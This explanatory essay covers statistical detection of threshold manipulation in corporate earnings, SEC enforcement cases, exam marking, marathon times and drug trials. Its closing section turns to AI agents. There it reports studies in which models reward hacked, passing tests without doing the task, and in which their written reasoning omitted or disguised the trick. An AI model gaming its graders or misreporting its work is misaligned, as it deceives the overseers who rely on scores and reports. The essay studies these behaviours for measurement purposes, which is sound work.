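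But 17 of the 413 cases had two identification numbers, because a year was missing from the data in the middle of the fraud. The program treated each of these cases as two frauds and did not relabel the earlier years. Ten of the 16 successes came from these cases. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found nine company-years of fraud, and 2.5% of its flags were correct, compared with 2.6% for the simpler model.

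Bao, Ke and colleagues replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that neither this issue nor their treatment of missing data changed their conclusions. They published a correction in 2022, which Gow (2022) examined in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* After the correction, the machine-learning model found ten fraud cases and the simpler model found eight, but the machine-learning model did worse on a measure that rewards ranking frauds near the top. Walker counted eight cases for each model. Gow concluded that the correction had overturned the central result of Bao et al. (2020).

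Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, recounts that the journal's investigation ended without establishing misconduct. Klein objected that the journal's report did not cover how the double numbering arose.

The new model kept its lead on one measure. If one fraudulent and one other company-year are picked at random, it gives the fraudulent one the higher score about 72% of the time, nearly 8% better than the simpler model. But this measure covers the whole ranking, and an investigator with a limited budget cares about the top. Each model flagged about 360 company-years there, and a difference of two frauds caught could easily be chance. Random picks would have caught two or three, so both models provide real information.

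Researchers have since added new kinds of data. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, used Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many natural sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, but invented figures may not follow this pattern. A score combining these digits with the F-score was the most accurate measure they tested.

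Language models can also read what managers write. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) tested them on Japanese company reports, and most detected fraud substantially better with the text than with the figures alone. A random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, still detected fraud best. The benchmark also revealed a tendency to treat large companies as honest and small ones as fraudulent.

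In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models accounts from SEC cases and asked them to judge whether managers had stated the true reason for a company's results. All the models struggled to connect the figures, the managers' explanations and the method of fraud. The researchers had used DeepSeek to help classify the cases, which could favour DeepSeek models.

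Language models are also hard to test on well-known past scandals because the outcomes may be in their training data. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) examined the calls on which managers discuss results with analysts. A large language model could still identify companies after their names were hidden, so its better score could not be attributed to the transcripts alone. Adding a simpler text model's score to public information about the company improved accuracy by 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the margin of error was several times larger than the gain. The study found no consistent evidence that managers' language signaled restatements in advance.

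### Learning from the cases regulators chose

All these models are built from known cases, and regulators choose which cases become known. Dechow and her co-authors explain that the SEC has a limited budget and pursues companies where the evidence is strong. Many of these companies have already corrected their accounts or have come to the SEC's attention through the press or an insider. The SEC may also prefer cases in which the share price collapsed, because investors' losses are easier to identify.

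A model fitted to these cases reflects partly what manipulators look like and partly what attracts a regulator. For example, companies that want to sell shares have a motive to inflate earnings, but the SEC is probably also more likely to review a company that is raising money. Either tendency would give new financing a positive coefficient in the F-score. If regulators then used the score to choose whom to investigate, they would find more cases among companies raising money, which would appear to confirm the coefficient.

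Manipulators that were never caught count as honest in the data. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* compares known fraud to the visible tip of an iceberg. If another 300 of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example are uncaught manipulators, and the score flags 76% of them too, then 228 of its 1,733 apparent false alarms are in fact manipulators. The share of flagged companies that are manipulators rises from 4% to 17%. But these 300 may have escaped because their accounts looked ordinary. If the score flags only 17.5% of them, the share is 7%. Data on known cases can't show which share is closer to the truth.

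Bao and his co-authors ended their test period in 2008 because regulators reduced enforcement against accounting fraud from about 2009, leaving more cases undetected. Gow points out that their model therefore predicts SEC enforcement rather than fraud itself.

Other sources of cases have their own biases. Donelson et al. (2021), in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*, combine SEC cases with settled shareholder lawsuits. This widens the sample, but shareholders tend to sue after large falls in the share price. Restatements are more numerous but often don't involve manipulation. Many of the restatements in the earnings-call study date from 2021, when an SEC statement about one type of security led companies to correct their accounts.

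### When companies know the cut-off

The M-score's formula and cut-off are public, so a company can calculate its score before it publishes its accounts and change the figures that affect it. The furniture company, at −2.21, could get below −2.22 by selling $20,000 of its customers' unpaid bills to a bank for cash. The sale would not change its earnings, apart from the bank's fee, so it would not correct them if they were false. But receivables would fall from $300,000 to $280,000, lowering the score by 0.06, and accruals would fall from 2% of assets to zero, lowering it by another 0.09, to −2.36.

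A company has little reason to aim for an M-score below the usual cut-off of −1.78 unless someone it depends on uses the score. According to Beneish, auditors mostly do not use it, but investors might, and his university offers an online calculator. If many companies did aim below the cut-off, a histogram of M-scores would have a gap just above −1.78 and a pile-up just below it.

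## From a pattern across companies to a finding about one

A discontinuity is evidence that some companies moved their earnings past the threshold, but as Burgstahler and Chuk point out, it doesn't identify which ones. Most companies just past it would have landed there anyway. To make a case against a particular company, an investigator needs evidence from inside it.

### The share of small profits that is suspect

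In the four-interval example, 260 companies reported a profit in the interval just above zero, where the smooth slope predicted 220. The excess of 40 is about 15% of 260, so a company picked at random from that interval probably did not manage its earnings to get there. That share is close to Dechow and colleagues' estimate of 10% to 15% for real accounts.

The calculation assumes that earnings management moved companies into the interval but not out of it. But a company with a small profit might have raised its earnings to match last year's, or lowered them to save some profit for a bad year. If 40 of the expected 220 left, then 80 others must have come in to bring the total to 260, and the managed share is 31%. Ordinary causes would lower the share. If no companies left and taxes account for half of the excess of 40, the share is about 8%.

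### The same companies before and after restatement

A restatement sometimes gives outsiders an approximation of unmanaged earnings. In *Discontinuities and earnings management*, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2013) studied companies that had settled shareholder lawsuits over their accounts, comparing the earnings first reported for the disputed period with the restated figures.

The original figures had discontinuities at all three usual thresholds. In the corrected figures, the discontinuities at analysts' forecasts and at the previous year's earnings were gone, and the one at zero was smaller. Sample selection can't explain the change, because the companies are the same in both histograms.

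This is the closest anyone has come to observing the cause directly, but removing the misstatements could blur a pile-up whatever its cause, as subtracting random numbers does. Some of the companies may also have misstated their accounts for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

A restatement also corrects only what broke the accounting rules. Optimistic estimates within the rules, cuts to advertising and the effects of taxes all stay in the corrected figures, and any of them could explain the discontinuity that remained at zero. Because Donelson and his co-authors chose companies already in trouble over their accounts, their result can't show how much of the discontinuity among all companies comes from manipulation.

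### Missing fours

Companies calculate earnings per share to a fraction of a cent and report the nearest cent. If the furniture maker with 10 million shares earns $2.24 million, it has made 22.4 cents a share and reports 22. Another $10,000 would take it to 22.5 cents, and it would report 23. A company whose tenths digit is 4 can therefore add a cent to its reported figure by raising its earnings slightly, so earnings management should make fours scarce.

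Nothing about selling tables makes one tenths-of-a-cent digit more likely than another, so each should appear about 10% of the time. Researchers know what to expect without fitting a curve. Taxes and low analyst forecasts also have no obvious way of making one digit rare.

The shortage of fours gets its name from *Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2022). An earlier version of the research covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. Fours made up 8.5% of the tenths digits in nearly 489,000 quarterly results, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*. That is about 7,300 fewer than expected, or about 35 times the standard error if the results are independent. Twos and threes were also too rare. Companies followed by analysts reported fewer fours, particularly when their results were close to the forecast.

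Burgstahler and Chuk found discontinuities at multiples of ten cents, which are similar evidence from digits further to the left. These take more effort to produce, because the furniture maker would need another $100,000 to raise its earnings from 99 cents a share to a dollar.

Companies that later restated their earnings or faced accounting charges had reported significantly fewer fours than others, and Grundfest called the pattern a leading indicator of accounting trouble. It is a weak indicator for any single company, because an honest company has a 90% chance of avoiding a four in any one quarter, so about 12% of honest companies will report no fours in five years.

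### The SEC's EPS Initiative

Allen Matkins' *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?* mentions that by June 2018 the SEC was reportedly looking into how companies rounded their earnings per share (EPS). In September 2020 the SEC (2020) announced settlements with Interface and Fulton Financial. It said these were the first cases from its EPS Initiative, which used "risk-based data analytics" to look for possible accounting violations.

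The SEC did not explain which data would attract its attention, according to Mondaq (2020). StoneTurn's *SEC Continues Enforcement Under Its EPS Initiative* offers a guess about the third company, Healthcare Services Group, which had rounded its earnings up in 12 of its latest 19 quarters. That record is unremarkable by itself, because if rounding up and rounding down are equally likely, about 18% of companies will round up at least that often by chance. Rounding would be more informative if the SEC counted only the quarters in which it turned a missed forecast into a met one.

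The screen gave the SEC a reason to open investigations, but the orders against Interface and Fulton rest on internal forecasts, accounting entries and emails. Neither order cites a statistic about other companies.

### Interface's five quarters

Interface makes modular carpet. The SEC found in its order, *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), that the company's controller had directed unsupported accounting entries over five consecutive quarters, and that the finance chief was responsible for some of them.

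In the third quarter of 2015, for example, analysts expected earnings of 31 cents a share, and the first draft of the accounts was two cents short. The controller told his staff to find "a pick up of about 740k". Later that day they cut the expense for a grant of shares by $628,000, which was worth almost a cent a share. The controller also added only $100,000 to the money set aside for managers' bonuses, although the company's own estimates called for about $1.67 million.

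The next draft was still just short. The controller and the finance chief then reversed the entire $225,000 that Interface had set aside for a consultant's bonus, although its contract required it to pay. The reversal added 0.2 cents a share, just enough to round up to 31 cents.

| Quarter | Reported EPS | EPS according to the SEC | Pre-tax income overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2015 | $0.33 | $0.31 | 5% |
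| Third quarter of 2015 | $0.31 | $0.27 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2015 | $0.28 | $0.26 | 7% |
| First quarter of 2016 | $0.20 | $0.17 | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2016 | $0.32 | $0.30 | 7% |

The entries turned a missed forecast into a met one in only two of these quarters, the third of 2015 and the first of 2016. In the fourth quarter of 2015, Interface reported a miss of one cent when it should have reported a miss of three. In a histogram of quarterly earnings surprises, that result would fall just below zero, among the companies that researchers often treat as honest. But the extra two cents made Interface's annual earnings beat the forecast instead of only meeting it.

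Interface agreed to pay $5 million, and the two executives paid $70,000 and $45,000. None of them admitted or denied the findings, except that the executives accepted them as true for the purposes of bankruptcy law, so they can't use bankruptcy to escape the penalties. The antifraud provisions that the SEC applied to Interface and the controller require only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors.

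### Fulton's late reversal

At Fulton Financial, which runs regional banks, the misstatement and the suspicious result fell in different quarters. Fulton owned the rights to collect payments on mortgages it had sold. When these rights lost value in 2016, it recorded a $3 million allowance for the loss, which lowered its earnings. By December, interest rates had risen, the rights had recovered, and an outside expert's valuation supported reversing the whole allowance.

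Fulton was already in line with analysts' forecasts for that quarter. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020), it reversed $1.7 million and kept the other $1.3 million. When the valuation in the expert's year-end report was higher than expected, a manager asked whether the expert could change some assumptions to lower it. The expert replied that "giving you a lower value is not a problem" and sent a new report within hours.

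In the first quarter of 2017, Fulton expected to beat the forecast by three cents, and it again left the $1.3 million in place. In the second quarter, managers wanted to decide late in the closing process, when they would have a better idea of earnings. They then reversed the allowance. Without the reversal, Fulton would have missed the forecast by a penny.

The reversal followed Fulton's policy and the expert's valuation, but the SEC objected that it came two quarters late and that Fulton's filings had described a valuation process the company had not used. A screen for companies that just meet forecasts would therefore flag the quarter in which Fulton recorded the right allowance and miss the two quarters in which earnings were too low.

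Fulton paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not charge it with fraud. According to a Fulton Financial filing, the settlement did not require a restatement, so a study of restated earnings would leave this case out.

### Later cases

In August 2021, the SEC said that Healthcare Services Group, which provides housekeeping to hospitals and care homes, had been slow to record the expected costs of settling lawsuits, and that the delay let it meet or come close to forecasts in several quarters. The company paid $6 million (SEC, 2021).

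Rollins, a pest control company, cut several reserves in two quarters, including a $1.3 million cut to a reserve for termite claims. When the first cuts in the second quarter of 2017 were not quite enough, the finance chief asked what he was missing, according to Cooley PubCo (2022). Earnings were finally 24.62 cents a share, which rounded up to 25. A&O Shearman's *SEC Announces Settled Enforcement Action Alleging Management of Earnings Figures* notes that the SEC chose not to accuse the company or the finance chief of intending to deceive.

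The clearest document is an email from Gentex, which makes dimming mirrors and other electronics for cars. According to the SEC's order, quoted in Cooley's *SEC Enforcement's "EPS Initiative" Chalks Up Another One* (2023), the chief accounting officer set aside $300,000 for a new bonus plan in October 2015. The next day he realized that this would make Gentex miss the forecast of 27 cents per share, so he cut the amount to $100,000. He told the finance chief by email that he "had to reduce in order to keep .27 per share".

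All of these companies settled, and a settled order is weaker proof than a verdict because nobody has tested the SEC's account in court. Companies may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. One related case, however, reached a judge. In 2022 the medical implant maker Surgalign agreed to pay $2 million over misconduct that the SEC said it had identified through the initiative (Nicodemus, 2022). The SEC also sued the former chief executive, who ran the company when it was called RTI Surgical.

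In August 2026 a federal court decided most of that case in the SEC's favour without a trial, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). The court found that RTI had shipped customers' orders early to meet quarterly revenue targets, that the chief executive knew of the practice and its risks, and that investors had not received adequate disclosure. Because early shipments change real sales, the case depended on what the chief executive knew and what the company told investors.

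### From suspicion to a finding

An honest estimate and a convenient one can produce identical accounts, as in the workshop example. The drafts and emails behind them may differ, though, and the SEC relied on those.

| Company | Knowledge of the shortfall | Timing | Support and past practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Draft accounts were two cents short | Entries followed the same day | Staff recorded entries on instruction, without analysis |
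| Fulton | Managers wanted to see projected earnings first | Reversal came two quarters late | The only time the expert revised a valuation |
| Rollins | The first cuts did not reach the forecast | During the quarterly close | No documented basis for the cuts |
| Gentex | The first accrual would have caused a miss | Cut the next day | No required analysis for either amount |

Each of these signs can be innocent by itself. Finance chiefs always know the forecast, and companies routinely adjust their accounts after a quarter ends. Fulton had made late entries in 2016 that lowered its earnings. Interface regularly recorded entries based on an email or a spoken instruction, so a missing document there could simply mean poor bookkeeping.

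They are much harder to explain together, especially when the amount matches the shortfall from the forecast, because an honest correction would match it only by coincidence. At Gentex, the only reported change between the two accruals was that the accounting chief had seen their effect on earnings. The first accrual shows roughly what Gentex would have reported without the target, though it also lacked support and may not have been the right figure.

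Such evidence can make manipulation likely even when the starting probability is low. Suppose that 20 of the 40 managed companies in the four-interval example made a late, unsupported entry that exactly closed the gap, and that 5 of the other 220 did so for innocent reasons. Of the 25 companies with such an entry, 80% managed their earnings, compared with 15% of all companies in the interval.

Investigators also have to check when a document was written. The SEC found that Interface employees had produced records that made it appear the company had support for entries when it made them, although it did not, and that someone had altered some of the records after the investigation began. Interface reported the problem itself after discovering it.

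### The initiative in 2026

Gentex, in February 2023, appears to be the last case that the SEC publicly tied to the EPS Initiative. Law360's *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* (2021) observed that the SEC had never formally announced the programme. The SEC's silence since Gentex therefore doesn't show whether staff still run the screen. Outsiders can't calculate the screen's error rate, although they can for the M-score and the F-score, because they don't know how many companies the SEC cleared after the screen flagged them.

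The SEC now brings far fewer accounting cases of any kind. It had brought 20 in 2025 by early December, compared with a usual 79, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025). Its actions against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 financial year, Randall (2026) reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*.

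In August 2026 the SEC set up a unit for financial reporting and accounting cases. Bandy, Lawrence and Correia (2026), in *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit Within Enforcement Division*, expect more investigations as a result. Bandy helped supervise the first EPS cases when she worked at the SEC. The article also reminds companies that the SEC's 1999 bulletin on small misstatements covers adjustments that managers make to manipulate results. Law360 (2026), however, expects the unit to concentrate on repeated and egregious fraud.

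The SEC has also moved away from charges based on negligence and towards intentional misconduct, according to Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* (2026). It still pursues earnings management, and in January 2026 it settled with the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland over adjustments that had inflated one division's results. Ervine (2026), in *'Back to Basics' Enforcement*, reports that this time the fraud charge required intent. Under that approach, an email like the one at Gentex matters more, and cases built on missing paperwork become less likely.

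The statistical evidence may become scarcer too. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. A company that switched would publish 10 results in five years instead of 20, which would raise the chance of an honest company reporting no fours from 12% to 35%. Many companies may keep reporting quarterly, since fewer than 10% of British companies stopped when the United Kingdom dropped its requirement in 2014.

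## Exam marks, race times and trial results: pile-ups with better-known causes

The SEC needed drafts and emails to explain the earnings of a single company. In three settings outside accounting, researchers could explain much of a pile-up across many results, because they had data on how the results were produced. Teachers in New York raised exam marks so that students would pass. Marathon runners pushed themselves to finish in under four hours. Drug companies stopped testing many drugs that had done poorly in early trials, so a larger share of later trials succeeded. In all three settings, unusually many results fall on the better side of a threshold, but only the teachers are known to have altered the numbers.

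### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

New York's high school students take Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s students needed 65 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and many could get a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers marked their own school's papers. If a maths or science paper scored between 60 and 64, state rules required other teachers to re-mark its open questions, so those teachers knew which students were about to fail.

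*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.63 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. Too few marks fell just below 55 and 65, and too many fell at or just above them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history and five times as likely in English. Students could hardly have aimed for 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted points into a final mark.

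Dee and colleagues used the bunching estimator, which de la Rosa and Niebuhr applied to earnings, to estimate how many marks teachers had altered. Accounting researchers have to guess which range around the threshold to leave out when they fit the curve, but Dee and colleagues could work it out from the marking rules. The range began at 60, the lowest mark that led to a second marking, and ended at the highest mark a failing student could reach with one more point on an open question. In maths it usually ended at 65. In English it extended further because one essay point typically added four marks, turning a 63 into a 67. The range around 55 followed the same rules.

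The shortage below each pass mark was about as large as the surplus at and above it, as we would expect if teachers had raised failing papers to a pass. In American companies' earnings, by contrast, the shortage is generally larger than the surplus. Dee and colleagues averaged the shortage and the surplus in the exam marks and concluded that teachers had altered 5.7% of all core exams and about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

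If teachers had only been correcting mistakes when they marked papers a second time, they would have lowered some marks too, producing a surplus just below the range for second marking. The distribution was smooth there. In maths and science, almost all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. The New York State Comptroller's *Oversight of Scoring Practices on Regents Examinations* reports that when state officials reviewed papers that schools had already marked, they found significant inaccuracies that tended to inflate the scores.

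The best evidence comes from changes to the marking rules. In May 2011, after newspapers exposed the pattern, the state banned second markings. The New York City Independent Budget Office attributes the ban to concern that second markings encouraged "home-team" scoring. In June 2012, about half the city's high schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. By June 2013, all the city's high schools used central marking. The table gives the estimated share of marks near 65 that teachers raised to a pass.

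| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the ban | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

In 2012 both groups of schools faced the same ban, but the pile-up disappeared only where outsiders did the marking. If the difficulty of the exams or the conversion chart had caused the pile-up, it would have remained in both groups. City officials said they had not targeted particular schools for the pilot, and the two groups had similar exam results beforehand. But central marking always came after the ban, so nobody knows whether it would have removed the pile-up by itself.

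The reforms show who caused the pile-up, but not why. Teachers altered a larger share of marginal papers before the main accountability rules took effect (60%) than afterwards (42%), which is evidence against the idea that they were responding to pressure on schools to raise pass rates. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses based partly on exam results, those schools altered a slightly smaller share of marginal papers than the others (41% against 44%). Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, so inferring a financial motive from the histogram would probably have been a mistake.

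### Runners who speed up for a round number

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) examined 9.5 million marathon finishes in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*. Patricia Dechow also worked on the accrual models and the F-score. Lower times are better, so finishes pile up below the threshold. In the minute before four hours, 92,970 runners finished, compared with 71,682 in the minute after. At three hours the difference was 51%. The bunching estimator gave a surplus of about 47,000 runners in the last four minutes before the four-hour mark.

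In many races, a chip on the runner's shoe or bib records when the runner crosses the start and finish lines. Runners in a large race may need several minutes to reach the start, so their chip time can be well below their time on the official clock. Runners usually care only about their chip time. Among runners whose two times differed by at least two minutes, the surplus just under four hours was 12.6% by chip time and 1.0% by clock time.

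For 868,039 finishes, Allen and colleagues also had times at 10 kilometres, halfway, 30 kilometres and 40 kilometres. They calculated when each runner would finish at the same average pace. The surplus of runners on course to finish just under three hours grew as the race went on:

| Point in the race | Surplus just under three hours |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 5.1% |
| Halfway | 13.7% |
| 30 km | 12.4% |
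| 40 km | 14.1% |
| Finish (42.195 km) | 28.2% |

Some runners had evidently planned their pace around the target from the start. But the surplus doubled in the last 2.195 kilometres, so others must have adjusted their effort near the end.

Most runners tire, and on average they ran this last stretch 7.9% slower than the first 40 kilometres. A runner on course for 3:59:30 at 40 kilometres who slowed by 7.9% would lose 59 seconds and finish in 4:00:29. To finish in under four hours, that runner could slow by no more than 4%. Runners on course for between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by 6% to 8%, while those on course for the ten minutes or so on either side slowed by roughly 8% to 11%. About 35% of runners right on target for a round number sped up, compared with about 25% of runners generally.

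Falsified finishing times could produce the same result, because taking 30 seconds off a runner's finishing time would make the last stretch look 30 seconds faster, as an official might do. The argument therefore depends on the earlier times, since changing the finishing time would not create a surplus at 10 kilometres or halfway. Chip timing also gives runners little chance to change their times.

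Outside rewards, such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon, explain little of the pattern. Three hours has not been a Boston qualifying time since 1989. Pacesetters, who run at a steady speed for others to follow, can't be the main cause either, because the pile-ups also appear in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no official pace teams. The published version of *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from 9.8 million finishes.

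Some of the surplus of 47,000 probably came from runners who could have finished sooner, since those comfortably ahead of a four-hour pace slowed down more near the end. The surplus is therefore not a count of runners who would otherwise have missed four hours.

Runners also seem to leave a margin for error, since more of them finished between 3:58 and 3:59 than in the last minute before four hours. Maths teachers could put a mark at exactly 65, but altered English marks were spread over several values above 65 because each essay point was worth so much. The sharpness of a pile-up depends on how precisely people can control the number, whether or not they do so honestly, so sharpness alone does not distinguish falsification from effort.

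### Drugs that never reach the final trials

A new drug usually goes through phase II trials before larger phase III trials, which matter most to regulators. Researchers summarize a result with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug made no difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. For *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2020), Adda, Decker and Ottaviani collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Each p-value was for a primary outcome, one of a trial's main measures of whether the drug worked. They converted each p-value into a z-score, which rises as the evidence gets stronger and equals 1.96 at the 5% threshold.

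If sponsors had nudged disappointing results into significance, there should have been a spike just above 1.96. Adda and colleagues found none after removing a misleading spike caused by Colgate-Palmolive, which had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, almost certainly meaning "0.05 or less". Earlier researchers had found spikes just above 1.96 in academic journals.

They then used a density test similar to McCrary's and found no significant jump for the ten largest drug companies in either phase. For smaller companies, they found a significant jump in phase III (p = 0.032) but not in phase II. Sponsors could produce such a jump in two ways, as this invented example shows.

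| z-score | No interference | Sponsors nudge near misses over the line | Sponsors hide half of the non-significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 to 1.76 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.76 to 1.96 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 1.96 to 2.16 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| 2.16 to 2.36 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nudging results over the threshold creates a spike, so the distribution drops again a little past it, whereas hiding results creates a lasting upward shift, much like the step that taxes produce in company earnings. Adda and colleagues therefore repeated the test past the threshold, at 2.01 and 2.46. They found no drop at either point for the smaller companies, which suggests that some of these companies left unfavourable results unreported instead of altering them.

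A lasting shift should produce no jump at 2.46, but the researchers found a second significant upward jump there, slightly larger than the one at 1.96. A sponsor has no reason to care about 2.46, so the test may be detecting irregularities unrelated to thresholds.

Phase III results were also significant far more often than phase II results, partly because companies are more likely to continue with drugs that succeed in phase II. Suppose half of 100 drugs succeed in phase II, and companies continue with 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. That leaves 30 successes and 10 failures. If each drug gets the same result in phase III, 75% of the phase III trials will succeed even though nobody has hidden or altered anything.

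To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of 1,773 phase II trials and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's chance of continuing to phase III rose with its phase II z-score, allowing for factors such as the number of patients and the condition treated. They then weighted each phase II result by its chance of continuing, so that a result with a 60% chance counted three times as much as one with a 20% chance. The weighted results predict how often phase III trials should succeed if selection is the only difference between the two phases.

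| Share of results that are significant | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| Phase III, predicted from selection | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Phase III, actual | 67.9% | 75.7% |
| Unexplained difference, in percentage points | 3.4 | 18.4 |

Selection explains about 85% of the increase for the largest companies but only 29% for the smaller ones, which were more willing to continue after weak results. The unexplained 3.4 points for the largest companies could easily be chance, but the margin of error is about ten points either way, so some failures may still have been hidden.

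The 18.4 points for smaller companies are too large to attribute to chance, but they don't measure misconduct. The prediction assumes that similar trials would produce the same average z-score in both phases. Phase III trials usually have more patients, and doubling the number of patients raises the expected z-score of a real effect by about 40%, which makes the unexplained difference too large. But some drugs reach phase III because of a lucky phase II result that is unlikely to repeat, which makes the difference too small. The study does not establish which effect is stronger.

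### Finding the cause of a pile-up

Dee and colleagues could identify altered marks because outsiders took control of the marking in some schools before others. Accounting reforms have not provided as clean a test. Managers still prepared the accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so they could still have caused any pile-up that remained.

A record of earlier steps can show the cause of a pile-up even when the rules have not changed, as the marathon times did. People must not be able to rewrite the record easily once they know the result. First-round marks would have shown the cause in New York, but the researchers had only final scores. A company's draft accounts can also show it, although at Interface someone altered supporting records after the investigation began.

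Researchers can't detect selection from the remaining results alone, so they need data on the cases that dropped out. The trial registry held phase II results for drugs that never reached phase III, so Adda and colleagues could include them, although the registry is incomplete because many sponsors never report their results. Accounting databases often lack data on the companies that researchers have to exclude. Repeated attempts create a similar problem. If students who fail can retake an exam and researchers see only their latest marks, failing marks will be scarce even if every marker is honest. Dee and colleagues therefore counted only each student's first attempt in a subject.

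## AI outputs just past a grader's threshold

Retakes are a bigger problem with AI systems than with students, because software can try again within minutes and discard failed attempts. Many AI systems are now agents, language models that run programs, edit files and act on the results over many steps. The grader that scores their work may be a set of software tests, another model or a person. If an agent's scores bunch just past the pass mark, the histogram could look much like Burgstahler and Dichev's and have just as many explanations.

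Those explanations are easier to separate for an agent than for a company. A researcher can give an agent the same task a thousand times and change only the pass mark, but can't rerun Interface's third quarter of 2015 with a different forecast.

### When a discontinuity could appear

AI scores can have a discontinuity only if the grader uses a fine scale, something of value depends on reaching a threshold within that scale, and information about the threshold can affect the system's behavior.

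Many benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, report only whether each attempt passed, though finer scores may exist. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to reconstruct a technical description of a robot arm. Three attempts by one model scored between 0.93 and 0.97 but did not pass, and a table of passes and failures would not show how close they came.

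A bunching test also requires a scale that extends above the threshold. In *Building to the Test*, Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, who had two coding agents rebuild a data table as a reusable software library and checked the results with 222 tests. An agent can't score higher than 222, so scores cluster there whether the agent aimed at the tests or just wrote a good program.

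A developer who rewards only scores of 80 or more gives a system an incentive to score just past 80, provided that higher scores take more work. As with company earnings, there is no such incentive if every extra point is worth the same.

A system can learn the threshold in several ways. The instructions may state the pass mark, or the system may find it by trial and error if it is told whether each attempt passed. Some thresholds, such as the 5% convention for statistical significance, appear throughout the scientific writing that models train on. Seeing how the grader works may also make manipulation more likely. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The scoring was visible in the first set, which may explain the difference, but the tasks also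 differed in other ways.

### Aiming at a threshold without cheating

An agent aims at a threshold if moving the threshold would change its outputs. It can do so honestly, for example by improving a program until it reaches the pass mark of 80 and then stopping. Reward hacking is raising the score without doing the task the grader was meant to measure. An agent that finds the answer key is reward hacking, but it will probably get full marks, so its score will be well above the pass mark and will not add to a pile-up there.

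Neither behaviour requires a plan. In reinforcement learning, a developer's program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose a model's scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer rewards only scores of 80 or more. About 16% of the outputs pass at first. If training raises that share to 60% by making all passing outputs more likely by the same factor, the distribution becomes about eight times as high just above 80 as just below. This can happen even if no instruction to the model mentions the number 80.

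Real training is less precise. It tends to strengthen general methods that each produce a range of scores, so it may blur the jump at the threshold or raise most scores well past it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) took four small models already trained on documents about a software testing environment and rewarded them for passing its tests. The instructions during this stage did not mention reward hacking. Over 500 training steps, all four models learned to reward hack, passing more often than the quality of their programs justified.

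The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they were doing. In the confirmed hacks, two models left out the trick or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time, and the other two did so nearly every time. A harmless explanation therefore doesn't establish that a model's work was sound. Because the training had not rewarded concealment, leaving out the trick doesn't show that a model set out to deceive.

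### Ten attempts and a pass mark of 80

Repeated attempts are the main innocent cause of a pile-up. Suppose an agent's scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 80. The agent learns its score after each attempt, stops at its first pass or after ten tries, and reports the last score. The table compares this agent with one that makes a single attempt and one that always makes ten attempts and reports the best.

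| Score | One attempt | Stops at first pass or after ten tries | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 50.0% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 70 to 75 | 19.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 75 to 80 | 15.0% | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| 80 to 85 | 9.2% | 47.6% | 32.3% |
| 85 to 90 | 4.4% | 22.8% | 29.4% |
| 90 or more | 2.3% | 11.8% | 20.6% |

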